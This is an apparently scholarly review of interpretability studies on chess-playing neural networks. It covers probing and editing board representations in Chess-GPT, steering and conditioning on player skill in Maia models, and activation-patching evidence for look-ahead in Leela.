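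In another comparison, they took the model's activations from six tokens later in the same game and added a scaled copy to the current activations. This left 55% of the probability on moves that were legal on the current board and 62% on moves that were legal on the later one. Unlike a random vector, the copy contains information that the network uses. But it contains everything about the later position, and adding it mixes the two positions instead of replacing one with the other.

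Davis and colleagues also changed several squares at once. In the Scandinavian Defense, White moves a pawn to e4 and Black replies with a pawn to d5. The model gives 75.8% of its probability to capturing the d5 pawn. They built an edit from four probe vectors, which adds black pawns on d7 and e5 and removes them from d5 and e7:

u = W(d7) + W(e5) − W(d5) − W(e7)

The edit turns the position into the one after 1.e4 e5, where Black's pawn blocks White's e4 pawn and leaves it no legal move. The model then gave a negligible probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

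The example shows that edits can add pieces as well as remove them. It also shows a limit of judging edits by whether the model's next move is legal. Moving the d2 pawn is legal after 1.e4 e5, but human players far more often move the knight from g1 to f3. A model trained on human games should favor the knight move if the edit has fully updated its representation of the board. The edit seems to have changed which moves the model treats as legal without fully reproducing the move it would normally play in that position.

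How well an edit works also varies with the piece and square. Edits to Black's pieces worked worst for queens on the first rank, especially on a1. Davis and colleagues link this to pawn promotion, which happens on that rank and is rare in the training games. A lack of examples does not explain every difference, though. Deleting a black bishop from b7 worked much less well than deleting one from b6, even though the b7 case was far more common in their tests.

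### Layers 3 to 7

When Davis and colleagues separated their edits by layer, changing the embedding or the output of layer 1 had very little effect. The effect began to show at layer 2, became substantial at layer 3, and weakened after layer 7. They conclude that edits work best between layers 3 and 7, and that a probe's accuracy does not predict how well its vectors will work for editing.

The gap between the best layers for editing and the best layers for probing is uncertain because the two sets overlap at layer 7. It could be anything from zero (layer 7 for both) to five layers (layers 3 and 8). Davis and colleagues plot the results for each layer but do not give the averages as numbers. The shape of the curves is again the clearer evidence, since from layer 8 to layer 12 probe accuracy stays within two percentage points of its peak while edits become less effective.

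Edits to early layers harm the moves less here than in Chess-GPT, where they made the moves much worse, probably because the intervention is smaller. Karvonen raised the strength for single-layer edits and subtracted the vector at every character. Davis and colleagues describe changing the stream at one chosen token, with a vector half as long as the normalized stream.

It is unclear which layers contribute to the 88.8% average. Davis and colleagues state that the layer-by-layer results come from the same edits, sorted by layer. If so, edits to the embedding and layer 1 should often have left the model's first choice unchanged, but it stayed the same in only 0.05% of all the edits. These two statements can't both be true if the edits were spread evenly across the layers. Elsewhere they write that edits succeed "even when applied to a small fraction of the layers", which suggests that the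 main experiment edited many layers together. The average therefore shows that board edits work in this model, but it can't be attributed to any particular layer.

The layer-by-layer analysis appears only in the preprint of January 2026. In the journal version of March 2026, Davis and colleagues keep the overall results and the controls but omit this analysis and the conclusion they drew from it, without giving a reason. They also cut the comparison between squares and another analysis, so they may have been saving space. The journal version still contains a remark that the probes' peak at layers 7 and 8 "will become relevant later", but nothing follows it up. The finding agrees with Karvonen's sweep, but the evidence is a single preprint figure from one model, without the underlying numbers.

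### Edits from sparse autoencoders

A probe can read the board fairly well and still provide poor directions for editing. Davis and colleagues found this with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few features chosen from a large set. They hoped each feature would correspond to one fact, which would make edits cleaner. They trained one autoencoder for each of the 12 layers, with 12,288 features for a residual stream of 768 entries. The reconstructions were close to the original activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

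They turned the features into edit vectors in two ways. In the first, they trained a linear probe on the features and converted its weights back into a direction in the residual stream by summing the features' directions, each multiplied by its probe weight. In the second, they subtracted the average features of positions without a given piece from the average features of positions with it.

Across 403,848 edits, neither method did much better than making no edit, although the probes on features read 88% of squares correctly at layer 10. Davis and colleagues report a 41% success rate in their summary, compared with 88% for ordinary probes, but the score with no edit is also 41.0%. The improvement is statistically significant only because the sample is so large.

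They suggest that the autoencoders split activations into parts that are convenient for reconstruction but do not match chess facts. For example, one feature might combine several unrelated pieces. A probe can still work with such features by weighting many of them against one another, but an edit made with the same weights also changes the unrelated parts of each feature.

This is good evidence that a probe's accuracy at reading the board need not match its success at editing it, but it is weaker evidence about individual layers than it appears from the figures. The layer 10 probe reads the board most accurately, but edits from ordinary probes have already begun to weaken by that layer. At layers 1 to 6, the probes on features read only 77% to 79% of squares correctly, about the same as an ordinary probe on the embedding. If the edits were spread evenly over the layers, half of them used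 directions with almost no information about the position. A fairer comparison would match layers and accuracy by comparing ordinary edits with autoencoder edits at layer 10.

### Why edits weaken before probes do

According to Davis and colleagues, edits fail in the early layers because the network has not yet encoded the piece, and in the late layers because it has already used the board to choose a move. Deleting the pawn does not change the scores for its moves if those scores are already in the residual stream. Davis and colleagues infer that edits work best in the layer where the network first establishes the fact being edited.

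Karvonen's sweep fits this account, though it suggests the network uses the board over several layers. Editing the board after layer 5 achieves 75% of the greatest possible improvement, compared with 61% after layer 6, 27% after layer 7 and 3% after layer 8. The largest drop comes when the edit is made too late to affect layer 7. By this measure, layer 7 does the most to turn the board into a move, but layers 6 and 8 also contribute.

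An edit after the last layer would fail however the network used the board in earlier layers, so the final drop to nearly zero is weaker support than it appears. Only the rate of decline before that drop can help distinguish between explanations, and other causes could produce the same rate.

One possible reason that late edits fail is that they are too weak. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream usually gets longer with depth, and a vector of fixed length makes up a smaller part of it. The formula that Davis and colleagues use does not correct for this. Apart from any learned rescaling, LayerNorm always produces a vector of about the same length, which is √768 or roughly 28 in their model. With η = 0.5, every edit is therefore about 14 units long, regardless of the stream's length at that layer.

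Karvonen found that single-layer edits need more strength than multi-layer ones, but he does not list the strength he used at each layer, and he did not search the settings exhaustively. He reached 98% by using a separate strength for each position, which shows how much the choice of strength can matter. That choice might explain some of the decline after layer 5. It could also plausibly explain the damage in the first two layers, where the residual stream probably has its smallest norm and the same vector would be largest relative to it.

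The probe's direction may also be wrong. A probe learns whatever combination of activations best predicts the piece, including signals that merely accompany it. Suppose one direction represents a pawn on c2 and another reflects how long ago White last moved a pawn. The probe may combine them because both help predict whether the pawn is there. Subtracting the combined vector then removes only part of the pawn's representation that later layers read, and also disturbs the other signal. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte et al., 2024) found a similar mismatch in ordinary language models, where the probes that were best at detecting a concept were not always the best for steering the model towards it.

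Several results in chess support the same conclusion. Probes on autoencoder features can recover the board state, but editing with them barely changes the move. Forcing a probe's score to the same value in every position works slightly worse than making every edit at a fixed strength. Adding the "empty" vector makes edits worse, although an accurate vector for an empty square should help.

The probe directions must be at least partly right, at least in the middle layers, because they outperform random vectors by so much. They also have a regular structure. Davis and colleagues show in a preprint that the vector for a white pawn on a square is close to the sum of separately trained vectors for "white" and "pawn". It is unclear whether the directions become less accurate in later layers. A probe might keep its high accuracy there by picking up traces of the board that no later layer uses.

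Finally, later layers might get the board from other tokens. In a transformer, each token can draw on information stored at earlier tokens. If an edit removes a pawn only at the last token, the earlier tokens still represent the pawn, and a later layer could copy it back. This is a real possibility in the 12-layer model, where Davis and colleagues describe editing one position at a time. It would explain why early edits fail there, since many later layers could restore the piece, but it would explain the late decline only if the later layers relied more on other tokens than the middle layers do.

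This explanation is less convincing for Chess-GPT, because Karvonen subtracts the vector at every character and the decline still occurs. It remains possible, however, because he trained the probes for White's moves only on the full stop after each turn number, just before White moves. At other characters, the network may represent the same pawn in a different direction. During Black's turn, for example, "my pawn on c2" would mean a black pawn, so subtracting that vector would leave White's pawn in place.

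The published results can't distinguish between the first three explanations for the late decline. If the network has already used the board, the edit is too weak, or its direction is slightly wrong, the model chooses the same move it would have chosen without the edit. Repeating the sweep with a range of edit strengths at every layer would test whether the edits are too weak. If no strength made edits at layer 7 of Chess-GPT work as well as those at layer 5, weak edits could not be the whole cause.

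Testing the direction would require a vector that does not come from a probe, such as the average difference in activations between games that differ only in whether there is a pawn on c2. If that vector also failed in the late layers at every strength, it would be much more likely that the network has already used the board by that point.

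## Player skill: where it is inferred and where it changes play

Chess-GPT never receives the players' ratings, but a linear probe can estimate their skill from its activations, and adding a single vector to its later layers makes it play better or worse. Skill is easiest to read at the last layer. Karvonen did not test skill edits one layer at a time, so the distance, if any, between the layer where skill is easiest to read and the layers where it affects play is unknown. Maia-3 receives the ratings as input, and raising them shifts the computation behind a move deeper into the network, by between half a layer and almost a full layer for the tactic Litman studied most closely.

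### Reading skill from a transcript

Strong and weak players make different moves, so a network that can tell them apart will predict the next move better. To test whether Chess-GPT does this, Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's Elo rating from the network's activations. He used activations from turns 25 to 35 because the opening gives few clues about skill. The probe's average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. The untrained network's error was this low because most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900.

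On the easier task of telling players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, the probe was right 88.6% of the time for the 8-layer network and 90.5% for the 16-layer one, compared with 70.2% and 69.3% for the same networks with random weights. This task leaves out the middle of the range, where most of the games are, so the result doesn't show that the network can tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player.

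Skill probes are most accurate at the last layer of each trained network, whereas board probes are most accurate about three-quarters of the way through. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and a range of possible moves in parallel with its estimate of skill, and that this estimate affects the choice of move in the final layers. The late peak fits this idea, but a probe at the last layer may be detecting skill partly from the predicted move rather than from a separate estimate. That layer holds the scores for the next character, which already differ between a strong player's likely moves and a weak player's.

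The probes on untrained networks also become more accurate with depth, which Karvonen calls peculiar and leaves unexplained. This may be because attention in an untrained network spreads almost evenly over the earlier characters, so each layer mixes more of the game's text into the current vector. That text contains crude signs of skill, such as how often the players capture. If a probe trained directly on character counts also reached about 70% accuracy, a rough average of the text would be enough to explain the untrained networks' result.

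### Two ways to build a skill vector

The skill probe works like the board probes, but with two classes, "low skill" and "high skill", instead of 13. If w(low) and w(high) are its two columns of weights and x is the residual stream, the log-odds of high skill are the difference between the two scores:

log(P(high) / P(low)) = x · w(high) − x · w(low) = x · v, where v = w(high) − w(low).

For any positive α, adding αv to x raises the probe's log-odds that the player is strong by α‖v‖². This won't necessarily make the network play better, because later layers may not use the direction the probe found as a measure of skill.

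Karvonen's second skill vector does not come from a probe. At each layer he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, again between turns 25 and 35, and took the difference:

v = mean(x in strong games) − mean(x in weak games).

The vector consists of all the average differences between the two groups, including any that accompany skill without being part of it, such as a preference for certain openings. Karvonen reports only probe vectors for board edits, so his results compare the two kinds of vector only for skill.

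Karvonen adds either vector to a constant inside the layer, which has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream at every character. The edit therefore acts from the first move, although the vector comes only from turns 25 to 35. He found that the edit stayed effective throughout the game.

### Stronger and weaker play from the same network

Karvonen had each version of the network play 5,000 games against level 0 of the engine Stockfish 16, which he puts at roughly 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal starting position and others from the position reached after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win. The results below are for the mean-difference vector.

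| Network and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games from the normal starting position, the vector helps only slightly. For the 16-layer network the gain is 2.7 percentage points, and with 5,000 games on each side of the comparison, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 2 points. Karvonen also reports the best of several settings, which tends to inflate small gains. He suggests that there is little room for improvement because the average rating in the training games, 1690, is already above the network's own strength, so imitating still better players would add little.

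In games that start after 20 random moves, the same vector multiplies the 16-layer network's win rate by 2.6. The standard Elo formula converts a win rate p into a rating difference of 400 · log₁₀(p/(1−p)). On that scale, the random start lowers the network's rating against this opponent by about 420 points, and the vector recovers about 230 of them. From the normal start, the vector adds only about 23 points.

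According to Karvonen, Chess-GPT plays badly after 20 random opening moves because it predicts how a game will continue rather than playing to win. Strong players don't open randomly, so in the training games a transcript full of poor moves usually continues with more of them. On this account, the network would predict bad moves here even if it could find better ones.

To check this, he ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random starts, and it classified 99.4% of them as low skill. This agrees with the explanation, but the test is not demanding. Random moves look like very bad moves, so a probe that used only crude features of the text might classify the games the same way. He doesn't report how the probes on untrained networks classify these games, which would have shown whether the trained network's estimate matters.

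The recovery in win rate is better evidence, because it shows that the network was already capable of stronger moves in these positions. But the vector restores only about half of the lost win rate in both networks. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen writes that he can't tell whether the other half is missing because the networks play unfamiliar positions badly or because the edit is too crude to bring out their full ability.

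The drop to 11.9% when Karvonen subtracts the vector is larger, at about 490 Elo points, but it is weaker evidence about skill. Disturbing a network is much more likely to worsen its play than improve it. Karvonen guarded against outright damage by requiring more than 98% of moves to stay legal, but that still allows almost one illegal attempt in every 50 moves. Davis and colleagues compared their board edits with random vectors of the same length. Karvonen doesn't report such a comparison, so some of the drop may come from general disruption rather than a lower estimate of skill.

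### The layers that Karvonen edited

Each of these edits changed several layers at once. Karvonen searched for the best range of layers and edit strength for each one, though not exhaustively. He numbered layers from 0, so the table below adds 1 to his layer numbers. The win rates come from games with random starting positions when he made the network stronger, and from games with the normal starting position when he made it weaker.

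| Network and aim | Vector | Layers edited | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, stronger | Mean difference | 5–8 | 31.3% |
| 8 layers, stronger | Probe | 6–8 | 24.7% |
| 16 layers, stronger | Mean difference | 12–16 | 43.2% |
| 16 layers, stronger | Probe | 14–16 | 42.2% |
| 8 layers, weaker | Mean difference | 4–8 | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, weaker | Probe | 6–8 | 3.8% |
| 16 layers, weaker | Mean difference | 2–16 | 11.9% |
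| 16 layers, weaker | Probe | 8–16 | 7.9% |

The mean-difference vector strengthens the networks more than the probe vector does, by a wide margin in the 8-layer network. Karvonen writes that it worked better in all the skill tests, but in his own figures the probe vector lowers the win rate more when the aim is to weaken the networks. The probe vector may simply do more damage. Either way, the direction that best separates strong from weak games is not always the best one for improving play.

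Every range includes the last layer, where the probes read skill best, but this does not mean that the gap is zero. As with board edits, a vector added after the last layer can only shift the scores of the next characters directly. It might make queen moves more likely in general, but it couldn't raise the odds of good queen moves over bad ones. The most effective edit should therefore come earlier, which would produce a gap of at least one layer regardless of how the network uses its skill estimate.

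It is unclear how much larger the gap might be, and the ranges of edited layers are a poor guide. For example, Karvonen's best multi-layer board edit in the 8-layer network also covered layers 5 to 8, although editing layer 5 alone worked far better than editing layer 8 alone. The ranges for the 16-layer network weakly support Karvonen's idea that skill comes into play after the network has worked out the board. The best board edit there runs from layer 6 to layer 14, while the edits that make the network stronger start at layer 12 or 14.

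A test like his single-layer board sweep would measure the gap directly. It would add the skill vector after one layer at a time and adjust the strength at each layer. No later study appears to have run such a test on a model trained on transcripts.

### Skill as an input to Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues made the players' ratings part of Maia-3's input at every square, so they are present before the first layer. As *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* describes the design, the rating vectors are identical for every square, and a single linear map turns the whole input into the starting residual stream. Leaving out the opponent's rating and any constant, the stream at square i begins as

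x(i) = W(board) · b(i) + W(skill) · e(k),

where b(i) describes the pieces on the square and e(k) is the blend of the "weak" and "strong" vectors for a rating k. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 therefore adds the same vector to all 64 squares:

0.36 · W(skill) · (e(strong) − e(weak)).

This resembles Karvonen's edit, except that the vector enters at the start of the network and was present throughout training. A probe could read the rating from the input, so it makes little sense to ask which layer first makes it decodable. Litman instead asks which layers contribute more as the rating rises.

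The 23-million-parameter version has 8 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are parallel units that move information between squares. Litman removes one head at a time by subtracting its output from the residual stream, runs the rest of the network, and records how much a chosen move's logit (its raw score) changes. Without changing the weights, he repeats this for all 128 heads at 19 ratings (700 to 2500 in steps of 100), which makes 2,432 ablated runs per position.

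He summarizes the results as a causal center of mass, which is the average layer weighted by effect:

center of mass = Σ (layer number × effect of the heads in that layer) / Σ (effect of the heads in that layer).

The effect of a head is the size of the change in the score, regardless of its sign. Litman counts the layers from 0 to 7. In an invented case with only three active heads, the calculation looks like this:

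| Head | Effect at rating 700 | Effect at rating 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| In layer 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| In layer 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| In layer 7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Center of mass | 3.6 | 4.7 |

At 700, the center is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.2) / 1.0 = 3.6. At 2500, it is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.6) / 2.0 = 4.7. The center moves 1.1 layers deeper even though the head in layer 2 contributes as much as before. A shift in the center therefore doesn't mean any computation has moved from one layer to another.

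### How far the computation shifts

Litman's main test uses forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. He selected 500 forks of the king and queen from human games on Lichess for each of four forking pieces. The main result covers the positions in which Maia-3 ranks the fork first at every player rating, which number between 238 and 368 for each piece. On the same boards, he tracked the network's highest-ranked move other than the fork and its highest-ranked blunder, meaning a move that leaves a piece free to capture.

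| Forking piece | Shift for the fork, in layers | Shift for the best other move | Shift for the blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | +0.55 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | +0.88 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.26 | +0.22 |

The center of mass for forks moves deeper at each of the 18 steps in rating, for all four pieces. When Litman shuffled the ratings within each position 1,000 times, the shuffled data did not produce shifts this large (p < 0.001). The shift is small relative to the network's 8 layers. For rook forks, the center moves from 3.13 to 3.63 and stays near the middle.

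Most of the change happens at low ratings. The first five steps, from 700 to 1200, account for between 52% (bishops) and 74% (pawns) of the total shift. For knights, the step from 700 to 800 moves the center by 0.169 layers, compared with 0.013 for the step from 2400 to 2500. Each step changes the input by the same amount, so the uneven response must arise inside the network.

Litman cites Tom Griffiths of Princeton University, who predicted that the shift might go the other way because a more skilled network should detect a fork early so that more layers can use it. That argument concerns what a network learns in training. Here the weights stay fixed, and the same network has to imitate both weak and strong players. It can add computation for strong players to what it already does for weak ones.

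He also compares the result with research on human players, which found that experts plan further ahead. His tests on chess puzzles give that comparison little support. He measured how many more layers the solution shifts than the best alternative move in the same position. The difference was +0.15 layers for puzzles with checkmate in one move, +0.10 for checkmate in two and +0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If layers corresponded to moves of planning, the longer solutions should shift more. The type of tactic made a larger difference, with +0.51 for knight forks, +0.30 for a checkmate by a knight against a trapped king, and almost nothing for sacrifices.

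### Blunders, quiet moves and the logit lens

In Litman's comparisons, the center of mass shifts deeper as the rating rises even for the best other move and the blunders, which both lose probability. This suggests that it does not only track the network's confidence, which rises for the fork because strong players find forks more often. The best other move's probability falls from between 13% and 15% at a rating of 700 to between 6% and 9% at 2500. The blunders lose more than half of theirs, except in the bishop positions, where they lose a third. Quiet moves, which attack nothing new, capture nothing and give no check, also shift deeper in Maia-3.

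These controls show that a move's computation can shift even when the move doesn't become more likely. The shift is roughly 0.2 to 0.3 layers for any move and larger for forks, especially those by knights.

The controls do not rule out every explanation based on confidence, because the center of mass ignores the sign of an effect. A late head that lowers the score of a blunder counts as much as one that raises the score of a fork. If the late layers raise the scores of good moves and lower those of bad moves more strongly at high ratings, the center of mass would shift deeper for both. Reporting the supporting and suppressing effects separately would show whether this happens.

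Litman also altered the boards to find out which part of a fork matters. In one version, the knight move gave check but did not attack the queen. In another, he moved the enemy king to a nearby safe square, so the knight move attacked the queen without giving check. The full fork shifted by 0.86 layers, the check alone by 0.40 and the attack on the queen alone by 0.34. He points out that the fork's shift is larger than the other two combined. The contrast is greater after subtracting the general shift of about 0.3 layers that even an unrelated move shows, which leaves roughly 0.57 for the fork, 0.11 for the check and 0.05 for the attack on the queen. The network appears to respond to the combination, not only to each threat separately.

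Because removing a head can push a network into an abnormal state, Litman also ran a check without removing any, using the logit lens to record where a fork's score first passed 75% of its final value. This point also comes later as the rating rises, almost without exception, for all four pieces. But like the center of mass, it depends on how much the late layers add to the score. If they add more, the final value rises and so does the 75% mark, even if the early layers do what they did before.

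### Three attention heads

The results for individual heads suggest that this is roughly what happens. L2H8 is Litman's name for head 8 in layer 2, the third of the 8 layers. Removing it lowers the score of a fork by 0.5 to 0.75, for every forking piece and at every rating. At low ratings it is the most important head for forks. Its effect is about the same size at high ratings, but its share of the total is smaller because other heads contribute more.

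For knight forks, the heads whose effects grow most are L5H2 and L7H12, in the sixth and eighth layers. Their effects are four to eight times as large at a rating of 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they account for 30% of the total effect of all 128 heads. As in the invented example above, the center of mass moves because deeper heads contribute more while the early head's contribution stays the same.

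Litman also looked at which squares these heads attend to. From a given square, L2H8 mostly attends to valuable pieces nearby on the diagonals, and its pattern varies little between positions. L5H2 follows the geometry of a knight's move, attending most strongly from the square of a valuable piece to a square where a knight would fork that piece and another. L7H12 shows a similar but less distinct pattern. He suggests that L2H8 computes something basic that every fork requires, such as where the valuable pieces are, while the two later heads do more specialized work.

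Litman's earlier *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) gives a reason for caution about these roles. He studied the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3 at a high rating. Removing one head, L5H5, lowered the score of knight forks by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by at most 0.14. But removing L5H5 changed the score of pawn forks by only 0.10, so the head does not seem to detect forks in general.

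He then tested other knight moves. Among those the network rates as bad, removing the head raised the score of moves that attack nothing by 0.78 and of moves that attack something by 0.27. He concluded that the head evaluates knight moves in general and that its most distinctive effect is to suppress bad moves that attack nothing. L5H2 in the larger network may have a similarly broad role, since its description is based on its attention pattern and its effect on forks.

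### Where skill acts and where it is stored

Litman's experiment shows which heads matter more when the rating is high, but not which layers hold the rating or which layer first uses it. The rating enters at the input of every square, and the residual stream carries information forward, so a head in layer 5 may still be able to read the rating directly. Or a head in layer 0 could read it and write a signal such as "look for knight forks" into the stream, and the head in layer 5 could respond only to that signal. The center of mass would shift deeper in either case.

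Removing attention heads also doesn't directly test the second processing step in each layer, which works on one square at a time. If the rating mainly changes those steps, Litman's measure detects the change only where it alters what the heads do. He fully tested one size of the network, but reports that early results for the 5-million and 79-million-parameter versions agree.

Two further tests would bring the evidence on skill closer to the evidence on the board. Probing for the rating after each layer would show whether it stays readable throughout the network. Subtracting the vector for a rating of 700 and adding the one for 2500, at one layer at a time, would show how late the change can come and still improve play. The vectors may need refitting at each layer, since the network could re-encode the rating. Until someone runs such tests, we can't say whether Maia-3 has a gap between the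 layers where skill can be read and the layers where it is used.

### What a low rating leaves in place

An older network in the same family makes it easier to see where skill enters. Maia-2, which Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, introduced, first processes the board with a stack of convolutional blocks that has no access to the ratings. Two transformer layers follow. In each, the players' ratings change the queries, the part of an attention head that determines which information it looks for:

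Q′ = Q + (e(player), e(opponent)) · W.

Tang and colleagues placed linear probes just before and just after these two layers. The activations before the layers cannot vary with the rating. Probes after the layers predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better at high ratings than at low ones. They predicted two simpler facts equally well at every rating, whether the player has both bishops and whether the player can capture the opponent's queen.

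*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 172 yes-or-no facts about the board, including forks, pins and threats to the piece on each square. It used positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and switches to the best move at some higher one. The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy across all the facts after the first transformer layer and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy on a typical fact varied little between ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% at the lowest.

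The two studies agree on the two simple facts that Tang and colleagues tested, both of which are among the 172. An overall evaluation differs from these facts because it depends on how the game is likely to continue. Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves to future work. It is not very surprising that the simple facts survive, because the convolutional blocks encode the board before the rating has any effect. A low rating would have to make the transformer layers erase that information.

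Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer to choose the best move, separately for each of 71 facts. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. They conclude that a low rating changes how the network uses its knowledge of the position, not whether it has that knowledge. Karvonen found something similar when a skill vector restored some of Chess-GPT's strength after a random start.

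The figure of 82.8% probably overstates how much was available, because the positions used for each fact were only those where the best move acts on it. One fact is that the opponent has a poorly defended piece on e5, and acting on it means capturing that piece. An output layer trained and tested only on such positions could often be right by favoring captures on e5, with little help from the activations. In line with this, the retrained layers did worse than the original one on positions selected for other facts, at all but the lowest ratings. Amplifying features linked to each fact, without any retraining, raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features.

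Success at the output layer also does not mean that skill normally acts there, as Jiao and colleagues point out. Maia-2 uses the same output layer for every rating, and the rating enters only in the two transformer layers. Retraining the output layer can compensate for an earlier change. Similarly, an edit to a late layer of Chess-GPT can improve its moves without showing where the network first estimated the players' skill.

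## Layers where Leela's move depends on future-move squares

When Leela solves a difficult puzzle, its move often depends on the activations at a square where one of its pieces will land two moves later, after the opponent has replied. This dependence is strong around layers 10 and 11 of 15. In later layers, the square where the current move lands matters most. Jenner and colleagues found this by patching one square at a time, on puzzles they selected because a weaker network fails them. How often this happens in ordinary positions is unknown.

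### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Leela's policy network plays strongly without search. A Lichess bot running a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600. A network could play this well by applying many rules of thumb to the current position, or it could use look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues define look-ahead as representing specific future moves and using those representations to choose the current move. Even human players don't need to look ahead in every position, so the team searched for puzzles that are hard to solve at a glance.

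They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. In each puzzle only one move wins, and Lichess supplies the principal variation, which is the best line of play for both sides. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. The team compared Leela, which has 109 million parameters, with Little Demon 2, a related network with only 390,000. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

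1. Little Demon 2 gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the line.
2. Leela gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
3. Little Demon 2 gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

If Little Demon 2 fails a puzzle, simple pattern matching probably isn't enough to solve it. If Leela solves it, the correct line is the natural one to look for in its activations, whereas a network that fails could be following any of many wrong lines. If the opponent's reply is obvious, there is only one candidate for the third move.

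About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. In a blog post about the work, Jenner writes that early results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and often small, and that they became cleaner once the team removed puzzles a weaker network could solve. The team chose the exact thresholds by looking at puzzles, not experimental results. But they adopted the filter after seeing weak effects without it, so the effect sizes apply only to puzzles that pass it.

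### Boards altered to affect only the stronger network

Activation patching also needs an altered copy of each board. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle, each with a single change. They added a pawn, removed a pawn, or moved some other piece to an empty square. They then discarded most of the candidates:

- Leela's probability for the original best move had to fall below 10%, since otherwise patching would have nothing to disrupt.
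- Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move could fall by no more than 0.2, which is a drop from 10% to about 8%.
- The change could not make the position much better for the player, because then some other move might simply have become very strong.

From the remaining boards, they picked the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

The weaker network, Little Demon 2, is used to exclude obvious changes. If the winning move puts a knight on g6, for example, an extra enemy pawn attacking g6 would make the move worse for a reason that even a simple network can detect, and patching would then mostly show how Leela detects attacked squares. When a change affects Leela but hardly affects Little Demon 2, patching tests what Leela computes and the smaller network does not. Jenner and colleagues report in their blog post that patching in activations from a randomly chosen puzzle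 instead made many parts of the network seem important, which didn't help to locate anything.

However, the computations that occur in Leela but not in Little Demon 2 are not necessarily look-ahead. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as Little Demon 2, and it could use them to store more patterns, and more detailed ones.

Leela normally receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one, but an altered board has no preceding positions. The team therefore fine-tuned the network to work from the current board alone. The fine-tuned version plays as well as the original.

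### One puzzle through the layers

In Jenner and colleagues' main example, White wins by moving a knight to g6 with check. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of Black's king on h8. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The altered board differs at h6, between h4 and h8, where a piece would block the rook's check and prevent the checkmate.

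The team patched every square after every layer, one at a time. In the early layers, patching h6, the altered square, has the largest effect. In the middle layers h4, the third move's target square, becomes important, and in the late layers g6, the first move's target square, dominates. The averages over all 22,500 puzzles follow the same sequence.

The beginning and end of this sequence follow from the design of the test. At the input, the two boards differ only at the altered square, so early patches elsewhere can have little effect. At the output, Leela computes the score of the knight move partly from the activations at g6. Nothing in the design requires h4 to matter in between, since White has no piece there and the move Leela has to choose doesn't involve it.

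Leela might represent the rook's move before the layer where patching h4 first has an effect. Before the first layer, the activations at h4 are identical in the two runs, so swapping them does nothing. A patch can have an effect only after attention has carried some consequence of the change at h6 to h4. Even then, patching can't detect an early representation of "a rook can come to h4" if it is the same for both boards.

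The later decline at h4 is more informative. In the transcript models, late edits may have lost their effect only because the vector was too weak or slightly misdirected. Patching avoids both problems because it replaces everything stored at the square. When patching h4 stops having much effect, the remaining layers no longer depend on what is stored there, most likely because an earlier layer has already copied it to g6 or another square.

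### The size of the effect

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduces the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. If Leela gave the move a probability of 50%, its odds were 1 to 1. After the patch they are

e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.15,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.15 / 1.15, or about 13%.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. These maxima average 0.55 in layer 10, which would lower a probability of 50% only to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because it picks the most important of 61 squares after the fact, while the principal variation fixes the third move's target in advance. This makes it unlikely that the third move's target matters only because it is a generally busy or central square.

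Individual puzzles differ widely from the average. In *38.3* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, Jenner says that the effects are usually large where they occur, often cutting a probability of 50% or 60% to about 10%. In some puzzles, the team saw no effect, even after all the filtering. They examined some of these by hand and could often find a reason, though Jenner concedes that this may not convince readers. He guesses that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that it matters less when simpler rules are enough to choose the move. A patch could also have no effect because Leela holds the same information at a second square.

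The target square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that removing information about it does no harm. If Leela no longer represented Black's best answer to the knight move, the knight move would not look any worse. The squares that pieces leave also matter much less than the squares they land on, and the team doesn't know why.

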